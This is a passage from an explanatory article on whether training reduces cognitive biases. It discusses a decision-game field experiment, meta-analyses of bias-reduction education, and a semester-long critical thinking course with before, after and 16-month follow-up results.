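The students had picked their own sessions, so better decision makers might have signed up earlier. The trained students did score slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, though the game itself may have caused this. To make the groups more alike, Sellier and colleagues compared only the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. The difference was larger among these students. Of those who had already played, 48% chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not.

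Alternatively, the game may have made students more cautious in general, which would also have led them to withdraw. Trained students were less confident in their decision, whether they chose to race or withdraw. But their written reasons suggest that they weighed the evidence less one-sidedly, which supports the researchers' explanation. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have tested this explanation better.

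The result provides little evidence about how long the benefit lasts. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had played within the previous 11 days. Chance could explain that difference, but because the earlier group was so small, chance could also explain the 9-point difference between it and the untrained students. This is also only one field experiment, as PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes.

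### The average effect across studies

In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed earlier work and found only 12 suitable studies that measured the effects of training at least two weeks later. Only one of these also tested whether the effects transferred to a realistic situation outside the training. They concluded that there was too little evidence that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

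A much larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), found 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants and 383 measured effects. Its main analysis combined 160 of these effects from 41 studies.

To combine different tests, researchers divide the difference between the trained and untrained groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

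d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If trained students make two fewer errors on average, and the standard deviation is four errors, then d = 0.5. Swaryandini and colleagues used g, a closely related measure that corrects for small samples, and found an average effect of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average trained student scores better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training did nothing.

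Even this modest figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every study either had a high risk of bias in its methods or gave too little information to rule that out. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a news release about the review, overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce, perhaps because people seldom get proper feedback on their judgments. Relying on resemblance, as people do with Linda and Tom W., was among the hardest biases to reduce. Franiatte and colleagues succeeded with similar problems, but they tested people immediately, on problems with almost the same form as those in the lesson. Such a test is much easier than recognising the same mistake in a new setting.

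The news release also says that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain a bias. This is consistent with the failure of feedback in the bat-and-ball studies, because people in those studies learned only whether they were right, while the release describes good feedback as rapid, clear and constructive.

Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that education can reduce biases on the tasks it targets. They leave open whether students learn anything deep enough to use outside the classroom and whether their real decisions improve.

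### A semester of recognising rules

A whole course gives students time to practise recognising a rule in many settings. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 students in five introductory philosophy classes at an American university. Two classes, with 113 students, taught critical thinking. The other three, with 284 students, were introductions to philosophy or a course on moral problems, and none of them taught the rules in the study.

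The critical thinking classes taught five rules:

- Do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Do not forget that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Do not count money, time or effort that is already gone as a reason for a choice.
- Do not judge an option without comparing it with the best alternative.
- Do not expect independent events, such as coin flips, to make up for an earlier run.

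Students first met each rule in a case so easy that most of them already followed it. In one example, someone eats a chocolate bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students saw that this was a poor argument, and the rest soon agreed. The example for the rule about alternatives was a person who may choose one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. The teacher then invited the students to commit to the rule and gave them a rhyme to remember it by, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

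For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder problems, with different rules mixed together so that they had to work out which one applied. They might have to apply the rule about causes to both an exercise programme and the death penalty, where their political views could easily interfere. When students forgot a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case, for example by asking whether the problem was like the one with the envelopes. Many then admitted, with some embarrassment, that they had broken a rule they had publicly accepted.

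This method closely follows the accessibility account. It assumes that students roughly understand each rule, and they spend most of the time learning to notice when to use it.

At the start and end of the semester, students read one short argument for each rule and rated how strong a reason it gave for its conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). One argument was that a new law must have reduced crime in Moldova because crime fell by 3% in the two years after it. All the arguments were weak or worthless, so lower ratings were better.

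| Rule | Trained, start | Trained, end | Others, start | Others, end | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Extreme results | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Past costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Alternatives | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Coin flips | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 0.18 |

Here, d measures how differently the two groups changed. By convention, psychologists call an effect of 0.8 large, so the effects for the first four rules are very large. Chance could explain the small effect for the fifth.

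The fifth rule concerns the gambler's fallacy. In the test, a fair coin has landed heads 15 times in 20 flips, and the conclusion is that tails will probably outnumber heads in the next 80. The best forecast is actually 40 heads and 40 tails, which would make 55 heads in 100 flips. The share of heads would then fall from 75% to 55% without tails outnumbering heads in the last 80 flips.

Bishop and colleagues suspect the question was too easy, because most students rejected the argument from the start and so had little room to improve. This probably explains only part of the failure, since the average rating of 2.19 could still have fallen by more than a point, and the ratings for past costs ended at 1.41.

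### Scepticism, selection and the follow-up

Students might have given lower ratings because the course made them suspicious of every argument. Bishop and colleagues therefore added two arguments that did give good reasons. One repeated the story about Moldova, but in this version crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without the law. The other was an argument against signing a contract that would lose $50,000, and this time it included a profitable alternative.

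Trained students' ratings of the two good arguments fell only slightly over the semester, from 4.21 to 3.97 and from 6.10 to 5.88, and these changes did not differ reliably from those in the other classes. General suspicion therefore cannot explain the large drops for the weak arguments. It may still have had a small effect, since trained students rated both good arguments somewhat lower than students in the other classes did. There was no such check for the rules about extreme results, past costs or coin flips.

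The students chose their own classes, so those who chose critical thinking may have been keener to improve their reasoning. However, the two groups gave similar ratings at the start, and the other students did not improve. Motivation alone seems unlikely to have produced these results, but only random assignment could rule that out.

Sixteen months after the course, Bishop and colleagues invited all the students to take another test with new questions about the same rules. Only 94 (24%) took it, 28 from the critical thinking classes and 66 from the others. For these 94, the table shows how much lower the trained students' average ratings were than the other students'. The last column divides the difference on the later test by the standard deviation.

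| Rule | Difference at end of course | Difference 16 months later | Later difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
| Extreme results | 2.82 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Past costs | 3.84 | 2.31 | 1.32 |
| Alternatives | 3.06 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| Coin flips | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the first four rules and describe them as lasting at least 16 months. Those figures reflect how differently the groups changed over all three tests, not just the gap between them at the last one. At the last test alone, the effect is below 0.8 for extreme results and above 0.8 for the other three rules.

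The difference for extreme results shrank by more than half. Students may have forgotten the rule, or the new question may have been harder to connect with it. The question at the end of the course was about a baseball player who has a bad game, does mental exercises and then improves. The later one was about swimmers who slow down after winning an award for a great race.

A similar share of each group returned for the last test. At the end of the course, the trained students who later returned had given ratings much like those of all trained students. But 28 people is a small number, and students who still remembered the course may have been more willing to take part.

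The test may have reminded students of what they had learned. It had the same format as the earlier ones and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the critical thinking classes. A student who saw another "statement of facts" followed by a conclusion had good reason to look for one of the five mistakes. The business students in Paris and the students who answered questions about baseball by telephone after a statistics course had no such hint. Their improvements were smaller, but they are better evidence that people use a rule without being reminded of it.
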